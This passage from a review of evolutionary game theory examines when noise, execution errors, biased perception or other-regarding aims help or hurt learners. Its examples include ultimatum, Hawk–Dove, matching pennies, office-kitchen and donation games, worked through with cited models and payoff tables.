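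In a small version of the game, the sum is 4 and a proposer offers either 2 or 1. Responders always accept 2, but some of them reject 1. If nearly all proposers offer 2, responders who would reject 1 rarely have to do so. Selection against them is therefore weak, and a little noise is enough to replace those that disappear. As long as more than a third of responders would reject 1, a low offer earns a proposer less than 2 on average, so proposers remain generous.

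Now suppose that noise occasionally replaces a player's strategy with a random choice between the two available, and does so ten times as often for responders as for proposers. The populations can then settle in a state where about 47 per cent of responders would reject a low offer. The low offer of 1 earns a proposer 1.59 on average and an offer of 2 earns 2, so proposers keep offering half. If noise is rare on both sides, this state exists only when responders are at least 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. Otherwise proposers make so many low offers by mistake that the rejecters die out, and proposers then offer 1.

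Noise therefore helps responders as a group, but an individual responder who always accepted would do slightly better, since it would receive the same offers and never turn down money. In this model the noise persists because it lowers a responder's payoff only slightly and is a fixed part of how players learn. The results on unobservable preferences suggest that selection would favour less noise if the amount could evolve.

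### Choosing how rational to be

*Strategic Choice of Preferences* (Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, 2011) introduced the persona model, in which players choose how they will make decisions. A player first adopts a persona, and the other players learn what it is. The player then acts as that persona would, although the real payoffs stay the same. A persona may be a set of preferences, such as a concern for others, or a degree of rationality that works much like β. The slow process is a person's learning over a lifetime, so the model doesn't need natural selection.

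One of their examples is the traveller's dilemma, in which two travellers claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays each traveller the lower claim, plus a small bonus for the lower claimant and minus a small penalty for the higher one. Each traveller would like to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest permitted claim. People in experiments often claim far more. The persona model can explain this, because if one traveller is known to be imprecise about small differences, the other has a reason to claim more, and both can gain.

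Suppose two players split a sum of 1 in an ultimatum game. A responder with sensitivity β accepts a share z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), and the proposer knows β and makes the offer that maximizes its expected payoff. That offer solves e^(βz) = β − 1 − βz when β is greater than 2, and is zero otherwise.

| Responder's β | Proposer offers | Responder accepts | Responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
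| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 7.5 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

A responder would choose a sensitivity β of about 7.5. With a lower β it rejects too many good offers, and below 2 it rejects so indiscriminately that the proposer gains nothing by raising its offer. With a higher β it accepts almost anything, so the proposer offers little. But if proposers can't distinguish this responder from others with β = 7.5, it does better with an extremely high β, because it then accepts every offer of 0.21 and earns 0.21 instead of 0.18.

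The sensitivity table from the kitchen example can also be read as a game in which each colleague chooses a persona, here a value of β. If each could choose β = 5 or β = 15, and knew that the other would adapt, both would choose 5, although both would earn more if they chose 15. Letting players choose their own degree of rationality therefore doesn't prevent the loss that natural selection causes in the same game.

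Wolpert and colleagues' account requires players to learn each other's personas, but a player might benefit from faking one. A responder, for example, would like to appear noisy and then accept every offer. Talk alone might achieve this in a single encounter. Over many rounds, however, a proposer who learns from experience raises its offers only after real rejections, so the responder has to keep rejecting some offers, and giving up the money, to keep the offers high.

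## Mistakes, exploration and random fluctuations

Randomness can also raise payoffs without acting as a commitment. The benefit often goes to someone other than the player who makes the mistakes, so selection wouldn't necessarily favour useful noise.

### Execution errors

Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, model execution errors in animals that have moved to a new environment and at first often fail to act as they intend. Each type of animal has a row in a table Q, which gives the probabilities with which that type carries out each action. If R is the payoff table for the actions themselves, the average payoffs of the types against each other are

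QRQᵀ,

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. Q appears twice because both animals in an encounter can make mistakes. The table changes as the animals adapt:

Q = (1 − λ)S + λI.

S contains the probabilities at the start, I is the table without mistakes, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as competence improves.

Their main example is the Hawk–Dove game, a snowdrift game in which two animals compete for a resource. Two Hawks fight and get −1 each, and two Doves share and get 1 each. A Hawk gets 2 from a Dove, which gets nothing. An animal that acts as a Hawk with probability h, against one that does so with probability k, earns on average

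1 + h(1 − 2k) − k.

Aggression is therefore advantageous as long as opponents are aggressive less than half of the time. At the start, Hawk-type animals act as Hawks only 30 per cent of the time, while Dove-type animals do so 60 per cent.

| λ | Hawk type acts as Hawk | Dove type acts as Hawk | Population settles at | Hawk acts in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | one third Hawk type | 0.50 |
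| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 | Dove type only | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.45 | Hawk type only | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 51 per cent Hawk type | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | one half Hawk type | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.2, the Dove type earns 0.618 against the Hawk type, while the Hawk type earns 0.613 against itself. The Dove type earns 0.539 against itself, while the Hawk type earns 0.538 against the Dove type. The Dove type takes over, but only because it fights slightly more often than the Hawk type. Mistakes greatly affect which type survives but barely change how the animals behave.

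Kleshnina, Filar and Gonzalez Tokman (2018), in *Nonlinear learning and learning advantages in evolutionary games*, say that mistake-prone types have a "learning advantage", because varied behaviour may help them when conditions change. By their definition, a type has a potential learning advantage whenever it sometimes carries out an action other than its own, whether or not these mistakes raise its payoff.

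Against a given population, execution errors directly help an individual only if its intended action earns less than the alternative. An individual that makes mistakes earns a weighted average of what its possible actions earn, which can't exceed what the best action earns. When half of all acts in the Hawk–Dove game are aggressive, both actions earn 0.5, and mistakes make no difference. If only 40 per cent are aggressive, fighting earns 0.2 more than giving way. A Dove that fights by mistake a tenth of the time then gains 0.02, and a Hawk that gives way by mistake equally often loses 0.02. In the donation game, a cooperator that fails to donate by mistake keeps what it would have given up, while a defector that donates by mistake lowers its own payoff.

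The case for mistakes is stronger when payoffs change over time. Suppose one action doubles a type's numbers in wet years and multiplies them by 0.4 in dry years, and another action does the reverse. If wet and dry years alternate, a type that always acts the same way shrinks by a fifth every two years. A type whose members choose the wrong action half the time grows by a fifth every year. The model of Kleshnina and colleagues doesn't include this advantage, because its seasons change how often animals make mistakes but not the payoffs of the actions.

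Kleshnina, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2020), in *The role of behavioural plasticity in finite vs infinite populations*, suggest that mistakes can help invaders blend in with residents. They let mutants carry out their own strategy with probability γ and residents carry out theirs with probability η. One of their examples is a coordination game in which two players of the mutant strategy get 10 each and two players of the resident strategy get 3 each. When the two strategies meet, the mutant strategy earns 1 and the resident strategy 9. In a large population under weak selection, a single mutant does better than chance alone would allow if

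(γ + η − 1)(γ − 2η) > 0.

A mutant that makes no mistakes (γ = 1) can invade if residents carry out their own strategy less than half of the time. With γ = 0.8, this threshold falls to 40 per cent, so the mutant's own mistakes make invasion harder. The condition becomes easier to meet again when γ is low, but mutants then play the resident strategy more often than residents do, so the labels "mutant" and "resident" are swapped, as in the Hawk–Dove game.

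### Mistakes in rock-paper-scissors

Mistakes can also stop a population from cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. If a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, the swings between the three strategies keep growing. *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2021) shows that execution errors can end these swings by making one strategy stable.

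In one rock-paper-scissors example, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2. The three types make different mistakes. When the rock type errs, it plays paper, while the scissors type is equally likely to err in either direction. A population of the scissors type becomes stable when λ falls below 0.4. The rock type would normally invade it, but now plays paper more than 40 per cent of the time and loses to scissors when it does. At higher λ, mistakes are rarer and the cycle continues. If mistakes become more common still, other types also become stable. Mistakes do not change the equilibrium if all types err equally in every direction and no strategy has a higher average payoff than the others.

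All three behaviours remain visible in the stable population because the surviving type still makes mistakes. Mistakes may protect behaviours from extinction here, but they lower the average payoff. When two players choose different actions, their payoffs sum to −1, so the average payoff at λ = 0.3 is about −0.30. Without mistakes, the population spends longer and longer periods consisting almost entirely of one type, and its members earn close to zero during those periods.

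### Variation makes it worth responding to partners

Individuals can learn something from a partner's behaviour only if behaviour varies, as McNamara, Barta and Houston showed in *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2004). In their model, two players play a prisoner's dilemma for up to a fixed number of rounds, and the game ends as soon as either defects. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 per round and mutual defection 1. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Each individual inherits the number of rounds it will cooperate before defecting.

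If everyone cooperates for 10 rounds, a mutant does best to cooperate for 9 and then defect, which earns 32 instead of 31. The next mutant does best with 8 rounds, and so on until everyone defects at once. If instead half of the population cooperates for 8 rounds and half for 12, the average is still 10, but the best choice is 11. It earns 24 against the less cooperative half and 38 against the rest, or 31 on average. Defecting just before the less cooperative half would earn only 26. The possible gain from meeting a more cooperative partner is much larger than the loss from letting a less cooperative one defect first.

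A few cooperative individuals are enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In a population where most players defect from the first round, a player who cooperates for 9 rounds does better than the rest if more than about 3.6 per cent of the others cooperate for 10.

McNamara and colleagues maintained variation through mutation, which changed the inherited number by one round at a time. Below a critical mutation rate, nearly everyone defected from the first round, and above it, the population was mostly cooperative. The critical rate was lower when the game contributed less to an individual's total reproductive success, because selection then removed unusual types more slowly. The maximum number of rounds, if greater than two, hardly affected the critical rate. Random errors in behaviour had effects similar to those of inherited differences.

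The benefit of variation depends on staying with the same partner, because someone who has already cooperated for five rounds is more likely than a random stranger to cooperate in the sixth. When players met a new partner in every round, cooperation did not evolve. Mutation, rather than selection, maintained the variation by producing individuals that would cooperate for too many or too few rounds. These individuals got lower payoffs than the best type, even though their presence made cooperation advantageous for others.

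Variation among partners can also make it worthwhile to learn about them. McNamara et al., in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, study this with a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then cooperate or defect. Suppose trusting earns 1 if the partner cooperates and −1 if the partner defects, while refusing earns nothing. If half of the partners are trustworthy, a player who knows nothing about them earns zero on average, while one who can check their past behaviour earns 0.5, minus the cost of checking. Checking is useless if all partners are trustworthy or if none are.

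Once some players check their partners, being trustworthy can be an advantage. If a trusted partner earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, defectors do worse than cooperators when more than half of the players check and refuse to deal with defectors, even if the rest trust blindly. But if defectors disappeared, checking would only lower a player's payoff, so nobody would have a reason to continue. Some continuing source of variation helps keep checking worthwhile.

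### Diversity in the traveller's dilemma

Variation can also get players out of a bad equilibrium, as in the traveller's dilemma, where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's claim. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues, 2022) uses claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus and penalty of 2, so both players claim 2 in the only Nash equilibrium.

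They explain why players might nevertheless reach high claims by comparing different pairs of options. If the only options are two neighbouring claims, such as 99 and 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so small changes lead to lower claims. If the only options are 2 and 100, it is a coordination game. Two players who both claim 100 get 100 each, while one who switched to 2 would get only 4. Once just over 2 per cent of a population claims 100 and everyone else claims 2, the high claimants earn more.

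In the infinite-population model, selection without mutation drove claims down to the minimum. With a very high mutation probability of 0.7, meaning that seven tenths of offspring don't inherit their parent's claim, the most common claim was 96. In simulations of 100 individuals, high claims also required frequent and large mutations. Strong selection made high claims less likely because it removed individuals with unusual claims before they could benefit from meeting each other.

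Under introspection dynamics, Ramírez and colleagues found the reverse. With β = 1, two players stayed among the high claims, and with β = 0.1 their claims varied over the whole range. This is because a player first picks an alternative claim at random, then compares payoffs. The random choice provides diversity whatever the value of β, and a more precise comparison helps the player keep good claims.

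If both players claim 2, for instance, a player who raises its claim loses 2. A player with β = 1 still accepts such a change about 12 per cent of the time. If its new claim is 100, the other player now earns 4 but could earn up to 101 by raising its own claim, so it accepts almost any large increase. Some imprecision helps the pair leave the lowest claims, but after that more precision is better. Ramírez and colleagues note that Goeree and Holt explained high claims by "noisy learning" in 1999, and they attribute that result to diversity too. Under either explanation, both players gain from the high claims, and the noisier player has no special advantage.

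### Gaining from fluctuations

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a penny from the other if the choices match and loses a penny if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, and neither then gains anything on average. But if random fluctuations keep pushing the learners away from this equilibrium, one may do better than the other.

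Traulsen, Röhl and Schuster (2004), in *Stochastic gain in population dynamics*, study two populations that play against each other. The share of each strategy changes according to the replicator equation, and random shocks disturb the shares. One population learns at a constant rate of 1, while the other adjusts its rate to

1 − tanh(αΔ).

Here Δ is the population's current lead in average payoff, and α measures how well it perceives that lead. The population learns more slowly when it is ahead and faster when it is behind, so it stays longer in good positions and leaves bad ones sooner. Shocks that are equally likely to help either side therefore benefit it on average.

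The gain in matching pennies is small. Without shocks, the two populations spiral towards the equilibrium, and from a random start the adjusting population gains a total of about 0.31 on the way, less than a third of a single win. Repeated shocks keep restarting the process, but even at the best level of noise the gain is a few ten-thousandths of a penny per round. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 5, the adjusting population's lead stayed below about 0.15.

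The gain is largest at an intermediate level of noise. In a simplified model of the prisoner's dilemma, Traulsen and colleagues find that the gain grows with the square of the noise when noise is weak and shrinks with the square when noise is strong. Weak shocks seldom create a position worth keeping, and strong shocks disrupt such a position before the population can benefit. In the full prisoner's dilemma, strong noise could even put the adjusting population at a disadvantage.

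This population uses more information than its opponent because it has to detect whether it is ahead, so it isn't a poor learner. A population that was merely slow would stay in bad positions as long as in good ones.

*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (Sanders, Galla and Shapiro, 2011) studies randomness that the learners create themselves, unlike the outside shocks in *Stochastic gain*. Two players repeatedly play matching pennies, each with some probability of choosing heads. They can't see each other's probabilities, so they estimate them from past choices. Each player shifts its own probability in the direction that would earn more against that estimate, by an amount that depends on its learning rate. The algorithm also pulls each player back towards its own average past behaviour, which prevents the shifts from growing without limit.

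If the players knew each other's probabilities exactly, both would settle at one half for suitable learning rates, and neither would gain. When they only have estimates, chance runs of heads or tails mislead them, and their probabilities keep circling around one half. Two identical players still break even, but if their learning rates differ, one of them gains up to about 0.01 pennies per game. This edge is small, since it takes about 10,000 games for the total gain to match what a player typically wins or loses by luck.

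The slower learner gains when learning rates are well within the stable range, according to a solution of the equations of Sanders and colleagues. A fast learner overreacts to chance runs in its opponent's choices, so its own choice probability moves further from one half. The slower learner follows and exploits these movements, and its own probability moves less, which gives the fast learner less to exploit. When learning rates are too high for the players to settle even without noise, the faster learner wins. Sanders and colleagues found that this reversal begins slightly inside the stable range, where chance is enough to push the players' choice probabilities to the extremes.

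### Being unpredictable is not the same as learning badly

The players in that model randomise on purpose. Such a mixed strategy protects a player because each choice is drawn independently, so the opponent can't predict it. In matching pennies, someone who tosses a coin before each round breaks even on average against any opponent. An imprecise learner also chooses randomly, so it might seem to get the same protection.

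Under the learning rule of Couto and colleagues, it doesn't. A player in matching pennies can gain 2 by switching from a losing choice to a winning one, so after each revision it holds the winning choice with probability

w(β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)).

Since each player makes half of the revisions, a player with sensitivity β₁ earns an average of w(β₁) − w(β₂) pennies per round in the long run against a player with sensitivity β₂. The more sensitive player always wins. With sensitivities of 0.5 and 2, the less sensitive player loses 0.25 pennies per round. A player with β = 0, who tosses a coin at every revision, loses 0.5 pennies per round to an opponent with extremely high sensitivity.

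The coin-tossing learner loses because it keeps its choice until its next revision. The opponent can see that choice and respond to it, so having chosen at random gives no protection. Selection would remove imprecision in this game, however precise the residents already were.

Noise can serve as a mixed strategy if the player draws a new choice in every round and the opponent must commit before seeing it. Suppose an opponent correctly predicts which choice a learner will consider better and prepares the counter to it. The learner loses an average of 0.96 per round if it makes the predicted choice 98 per cent of the time, 0.46 if it does so 73 per cent of the time, and nothing if it chooses by tossing a coin.

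Even then, the noise has to produce the right proportions. If the payoff for matching on heads is 3 instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay the same, the player who wants to match should choose heads only a third of the time. This guarantees an average of at least 0.33 per round. If the player tosses a coin instead, an opponent who always chooses tails can hold that average to zero. Imprecise comparison pushes choices towards equal proportions, which are not the best ones in many games.

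### When the payoffs themselves are random

A last source of randomness lies in the payoffs. The random shocks that everyone shares in the model of Wang and colleagues average out to zero, yet they can preserve cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If x is the share of cooperators, it changes at a rate proportional to

x(1 − x) [π_C − π_D + (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²],

where π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shocks affect each. The added term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so it favours whichever strategy is rarer.

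Suppose a shock is equally likely to double or halve the fitness of a rare type relative to everyone else. On average, the shock multiplies the rare type's relative fitness by 1.25. The common type gets no similar benefit, because its members mostly compete with each other.

In one of their examples, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection 0, a lone cooperator −1 and a lone defector 8. Suppose the shocks are proportional to these payoffs, and the factor k is the strength of the shocks after adjusting for the intensity of selection.

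| Strength of shocks | Outcome |
|---|---|
| k below 1.22 | everyone defects |
| k from 1.22 to 1.41 | everyone defects, or the two strategies coexist, depending on the start |
| k above 1.41 | the two strategies always coexist |

Just above the second threshold, about a third of the population cooperates and the average payoff is 1.67 instead of zero. But this requires very large shocks. At the selection intensity that Wang and colleagues use in their illustrations, the standard deviation of the shocks at that threshold is about 4.5 times the payoffs.

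The result also depends on how strategies spread. It holds when individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, but Wang and colleagues find no effect when they compare payoffs in pairs. In pairwise comparison, a shock favouring cooperation raises the chance of switching to it as much as an equal shock against it lowers that chance, so the two cancel when selection is weak.

Random payoffs can make precise learners look noisy. A player with β = 16 that is cleaning the office kitchen alone normally stops with probability 0.17 when it revises. If a shock raises or lowers the gain from stopping by 0.5, with equal chances, that probability becomes 0.50 on average. An observer who only counted stops would think the player chose by tossing a coin, although it nearly always chooses the better action given the current payoffs. A less sensitive mutant in the same office would face the same shocks,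 so any advantage it had would come from its own imprecision, not from the random payoffs.

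## Whether the advantage survives under other learning rules

Under introspection dynamics, a learner has no memory of earlier rounds. People and animals usually draw on longer experience, so they respond less to what a partner is doing at the moment. Noise can still be an advantage among learners with longer memories, but often in different games.

### Learning from accumulated experience

Couto and colleagues tested four other learning rules, all of them special cases of experience-weighted attraction learning, a model that Camerer and Ho introduced in 1999. The learner keeps a score for each strategy and usually plays the one with the higher score. Dridi and Lehmann (2014), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, apply the model to animals and call these scores motivations. After each round, the motivation M(a) for strategy a changes to

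M′(a) = [φ·n·M(a) + w(a)·π(a)] / n′, where n′ = 1 + ρ·n.

Here π(a) is the payoff of strategy a against what the coplayer has just done. The weight w(a) is 1 if the learner played a and δ if it didn't, so δ measures how much a learner takes account of payoffs it missed. The number n counts past experience, and φ and ρ determine how quickly old motivations and old experience fade. The learner then plays C with probability

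1 / (1 + exp(−λ[M(C) − M(D)])).

The parameter λ has the same role as β in introspection dynamics. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) calls it payoff sensitivity or intensity of choice. The formula also describes a learner that adds a random error to each motivation and then picks the action with the larger total.

The four rules differ in which payoffs the learner counts and whether it averages or adds them. The definitions in the table come from Dridi and Lehmann, who call two kinds of reinforcement learning "pure" and "exploratory".

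| Rule | Payoffs that count | Motivation for strategy a after round t |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic fictitious play | Earned and missed | [t·M(a) + π(a)] / (t + 1) |
| Payoff-informed learning | Earned and missed | M(a) + π(a)/(t + 1) |
| Exploratory reinforcement learning | Earned only | As in fictitious play, but π(a) counts as zero if the learner didn't play a |
| Pure reinforcement learning | Earned only | As in payoff-informed learning, but M(a) stays the same if the learner didn't play a |

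A reinforcement learner needs to observe only its own payoff. Under the other two rules, a learner must know what the strategy it didn't play would have earned, which usually requires seeing the coplayer's action and knowing the game.

For each of the four rules, Couto and colleagues found stage games in which λ evolves to a finite value. As with introspection dynamics, these were mostly snowdrift games and stag hunts, which have more than one equilibrium, and a finite λ could again help a learner reach the equilibrium it prefers. But for the same stage game, the pairwise invasibility plots could look quite different between rules. Noise can therefore be advantageous under many rules, but whether it helps or harms in a given game may depend on the rule.

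### The office kitchen with memory

The difference can be large in the kitchen example. Suppose a colleague has cleaned in 30 per cent of rounds over a long period. Against that record, cleaning earns 0.37 on average and idling earns 0.45, so a player who follows stochastic fictitious play with λ = 16 cleans with probability 0.22, even if the colleague is currently idle. Under introspection dynamics with β = 16, the same player would clean with probability 0.83 beside an idle colleague. Memory thus removes the quick response that the noisy player was exploiting.

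Because fictitious play averages payoffs, the motivations settle down over time. Each player then cleans with a steady probability. If the noisy player (λ = 2) cleans with probability x and the sharp player (λ = 16) with probability y, these must satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(0.1 − 0.6y)))

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−16(0.1 − 0.6x))).

The terms 0.1 − 0.6y and 0.1 − 0.6x are the average gains from cleaning. The only solution is x = 0.542 and y = 0.027, so the noisy player now does nearly all the cleaning. The following table compares the payoffs under the two rules, including those for the second kitchen game, in which a dirty kitchen is especially unpleasant.

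| Game | Learning rule | Player with sensitivity 2 earns | Player with sensitivity 16 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (A = −0.5, B = −0.1) | Introspection dynamics | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| Kitchen (A = −0.5, B = −0.1) | Stochastic fictitious play | 0.085 | 0.807 |
| Unpleasant kitchen (A = −0.1, B = −0.5) | Introspection dynamics | 0.757 | 0.803 |
| Unpleasant kitchen (A = −0.1, B = −0.5) | Stochastic fictitious play | 1.032 | 0.723 |

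In both games, changing the learning rule reverses which player earns more. A noisy player cleans about half the time whatever happens. In the first kitchen, idling is the better reply to anyone who cleans more than one sixth of the time, so the sharp player hardly ever cleans. In the unpleasant kitchen, idling is better only against someone who cleans more than five sixths of the time, so the sharp player cleans in 97 per cent of rounds and the noisy player benefits.

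This changes how selection acts on λ. In the first kitchen, where λ settled at 5.58 under introspection dynamics, the selection gradient under fictitious play is positive at least up to λ = 7.6. Above that value, two equally sensitive players stop behaving alike, and one becomes the regular cleaner. In the unpleasant kitchen, λ rises from zero only to a singular point at about 1.45. At this point, residents earn 0.707, a mutant that chooses at random with equal odds earns 0.0004 more, and a mutant with λ = 5 earns 0.003 more, so the population can split into noisier and sharper learners.

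In the donation game, memory of the coplayer's behaviour is irrelevant, and selection removes the noise under both rules.

### When noise becomes slowness

Payoff-informed learning adds payoffs up instead of averaging them. Later rounds count for less, but the total keeps growing, so choices gradually become less noisy. If one strategy always earns 0.1 more than the other, a learner with λ = 2 and no initial preference chooses it with probability 0.79 after 1,000 rounds and 0.94 after a million. A learner with a higher λ reaches these probabilities in fewer rounds, so under this rule a low λ amounts to slower learning.

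Dridi and Lehmann derive an equation for how the choice probabilities of such learners change on average. If x and y are the probabilities that two players cooperate, the first changes at the rate

λ₁·x(1 − x)·(average gain from cooperating when the coplayer cooperates with probability y),

on a time scale that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is the replicator equation from the Red King model, with the sensitivities λ₁ and λ₂ in place of the evolutionary speeds r₁ and r₂. The analogy between noise and slowness, which was loose for introspection dynamics, becomes exact.

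The conclusions about slow species therefore carry over. If both players start by choosing at random, the noisier one tends to get the better role when the threshold is above one half, as in the unpleasant kitchen, and the sharper one tends to get it in the first kitchen. This is only a tendency because the equation leaves out luck. In simulations of related pairs, Dridi and Lehmann found that learners with no initial preference could reach any of the stable outcomes, because single payoffs have a large effect in the early rounds.

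### Learning only from what one has earned

Reinforcement learners can settle on outcomes that aren't equilibria. Dridi and Lehmann give the example of a Hawk–Dove game in which two Doves earn 2.5 each, two Hawks lose 0.5 each, and a Hawk facing a Dove earns 5 while the Dove earns nothing. Two pure reinforcement learners can end up both playing Dove permanently. Either would gain by switching to Hawk alone, but neither takes account of the 5 it could earn, and every round reinforces playing Dove. If one of them is a payoff-informed learner instead, this outcome is no longer stable, and one ends up playing Hawk and the other Dove.

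Adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference under introspection dynamics, because only differences between payoffs count, but it can change the outcome for reinforcement learners. Two Hawks can't make a habit of fighting if each gets a payoff of −0.5 from a fight, but they could if every payoff were higher by 1, because each would then get 0.5. Classifying games by A and B alone therefore works for introspection dynamics but is incomplete for reinforcement learners.

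Too high a sensitivity can also trap a reinforcement learner. In one simulation, two players with λ = 1,000 both started with a strong preference for Hawk. They fought for about 2,000 rounds before one of them changed, because a very sensitive learner hardly ever tries the strategy with the lower score, even when its early preferences are wrong.

This disadvantage of precision doesn't depend on how others react. Dridi and Lehmann also model animals that look for food in two kinds of patches, worth 5.3 and 5, while others follow them and take half of what they find. An exploratory reinforcement learner with an extremely high λ ends up visiting only one kind, determined by its early preferences, and it is the better kind in just 51 per cent of cases. When followers make up 38 per cent of the population, the share at which the population settles, the same equations give a learner with λ = 0.45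 a 65 per cent chance of choosing the better patch on each visit. Its occasional visits to the other patch keep it from getting stuck. A very precise fictitious player doesn't need this noise, since it knows what the other patch would have yielded and nearly always goes to the better one.

### Bias instead of noise

A noisy learner errs in both directions, but a biased learner errs mostly in one, so bias can bring a learner closer to a commitment than noise can. If two players in the first kitchen follow introspection dynamics with β = 16, and one of them undervalues cleaning by 0.3, that player nearly always stays idle and earns 1.24. Noise alone can raise a player's payoff against the same colleague only to about 0.91. The advantage of the bias disappears when it becomes common, because two players who share it leave the kitchen dirty and earn 0.06 each.

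Leimar and McNamara (2019) found that such a bias can evolve in public goods games, in which several individuals contribute to something that benefits all of them. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this result as showing that learners who invest in a joint project, such as parents caring for their young, can evolve to perceive the cost of investing as higher than it is, and therefore invest less.

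A simple example with two parents shows why. If they invest x and y, let the first parent's fitness be

2(x + y) − (x + y)²/2 − x²/2,

where the last term is the cost of its own investment. Two parents who perceive the cost correctly learn to invest 0.67 each, and both have a fitness of 1.56. If one of them perceives the cost as twice what it is, it invests 0.40, the other makes up for part of the difference by investing 0.80, and the biased parent's fitness rises to 1.60. Selection therefore favours exaggerating the cost. It stops when everyone perceives the cost as 1.62 times its true value, since a parent who exaggerated further would lose more in care for the young than it gained from its partner's extra work. Both parents then have a fitness of 1.45, less than two unbiased parents.

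McNamara and colleagues study situations in which an action is more rewarding when fewer others choose it. In their introductory example, five individuals repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns one point for every other member who chose the other action. If everyone chooses at random, each earns 2 on average. If one individual always chooses the second action and the other four learn, the learners adjust until both actions earn them the same, which happens when each chooses the second action a third of the time. The individual who doesn't learn then earns 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67. It would earn the same by always choosing the first action, so always choosing either action is better than choosing between them at random.

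Their main models, which use groups of ten, replace the stubborn individual with learners that inherit a bias. The models use two reinforcement rules. In action-value learning, an individual estimates the reward from each action separately, and the bias inflates one kind of reward and deflates the other. In actor-critic learning, an individual has a preference between the actions and an estimate of its overall reward, and the bias is in its initial preference.

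In the producer–scrounger game, some animals search for food and others wait for them to find it. A searcher that finds food eats 2 units and shares another 3 equally with the scroungers. Under action-value learning, selection leads the animals to value scrounged food about 11 per cent more than the same amount found by searching. But this bias is a fitness minimum, so mutants with a larger or smaller bias can invade.

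McNamara and colleagues also simulated 50,000 generations. When individuals inherited their bias from one parent, the population evolved into three types under action-value learning. One overvalued scrounging, another overvalued searching, and a third had little bias and adapted to whatever group it was in. Under actor-critic learning, the population evolved into two types, committed scroungers and flexible learners. An extreme bias helps an individual whose partners have the opposite bias but harms one whose partners share it, which may explain why flexible individuals survive. With sexual reproduction, mixing between parents kept the population from splitting into separate types.

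In the Hawk–Dove game, bias also evolved to a point with some sign of disruptive selection, but the effect was very weak. It was much stronger when bias varied together with fighting ability. An animal that fights badly and tends to avoid fights from the start can do well if its lower ability helps it in other ways.

This splitting resembles the branching in stag hunts under introspection dynamics, but here the evolving trait is the direction of learners' mistakes, which can differ even among equally precise learners. The model of Couto and colleagues doesn't allow such differences, so it can't show whether noise would persist if a suitable bias could also evolve.

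### Errors in thinking ahead

A player may also reason wrongly about what others will do next. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The first player can end the game by taking 4 and leaving 1 for the other. If the first passes, the second can take 8 and leave 2. After another pass, the first can take 16 and leave 4, and after a third, the second can take 32 and leave 8. If nobody ends the game, the first player gets 64 and the second gets 16.

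At the last turn, the second player does better by taking 32 than by passing and getting 16. Knowing this, the first player should end the game one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so perfect reasoners stop immediately, with 4 for the first player and 1 for the second. A first player who passes at the start gets only 2 if the second then ends the game, but can take 16 if the second also passes. Passing at the start is worthwhile if at least one in seven partners would pass, and the same fraction applies to the second player's first turn.

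Optimism lowers a player's payoff among perfect reasoners but raises it once enough others are optimistic too. The partner also benefits, getting 8 instead of 1 even by ending the game immediately. In a population with enough optimists, an accurate learner who had seen how often partners pass would also pass, so the bias is an advantage only over players who reason as if everyone else were perfect. Symmetric noise in reasoning could help optimism spread by making partners sometimes pass by mistake.

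### Learning with other aims

Noise and bias both distort a learner's judgement of its own payoff, but a learner could also judge payoffs perfectly and aim for something other than its own gain. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares a selfish rule with fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL).

Their learners choose strategies for a whole repeated game. A strategy sets the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. From time to time, a learner considers a slightly altered strategy. A selfish learner adopts it only if it would increase the learner's own payoff. An FMTL learner sometimes adopts it only if it would increase the players' joint payoff, and at other times only if it would bring their payoffs closer together. The larger the current difference between the payoffs, the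 more often the learner uses the second test.

In a donation game in which helping costs 1 and gives the coplayer 2, two selfish learners who started with random strategies reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs and mutual defection in most of the others. When one of the two was an FMTL learner instead, most pairs ended up cooperating.

When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL learner tries to raise the joint payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. Because payoffs are now unequal, the FMTL learner gives more weight to fairness and moves towards strategies that cooperate mainly with a cooperative partner. Once cooperation becomes the more profitable reply, the selfish learner cooperates more.

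The process takes time, and the length of learning determines which rule selection favours.

| Opportunities to revise | Outcome of selection in the donation game |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over, even if it is rare at first |

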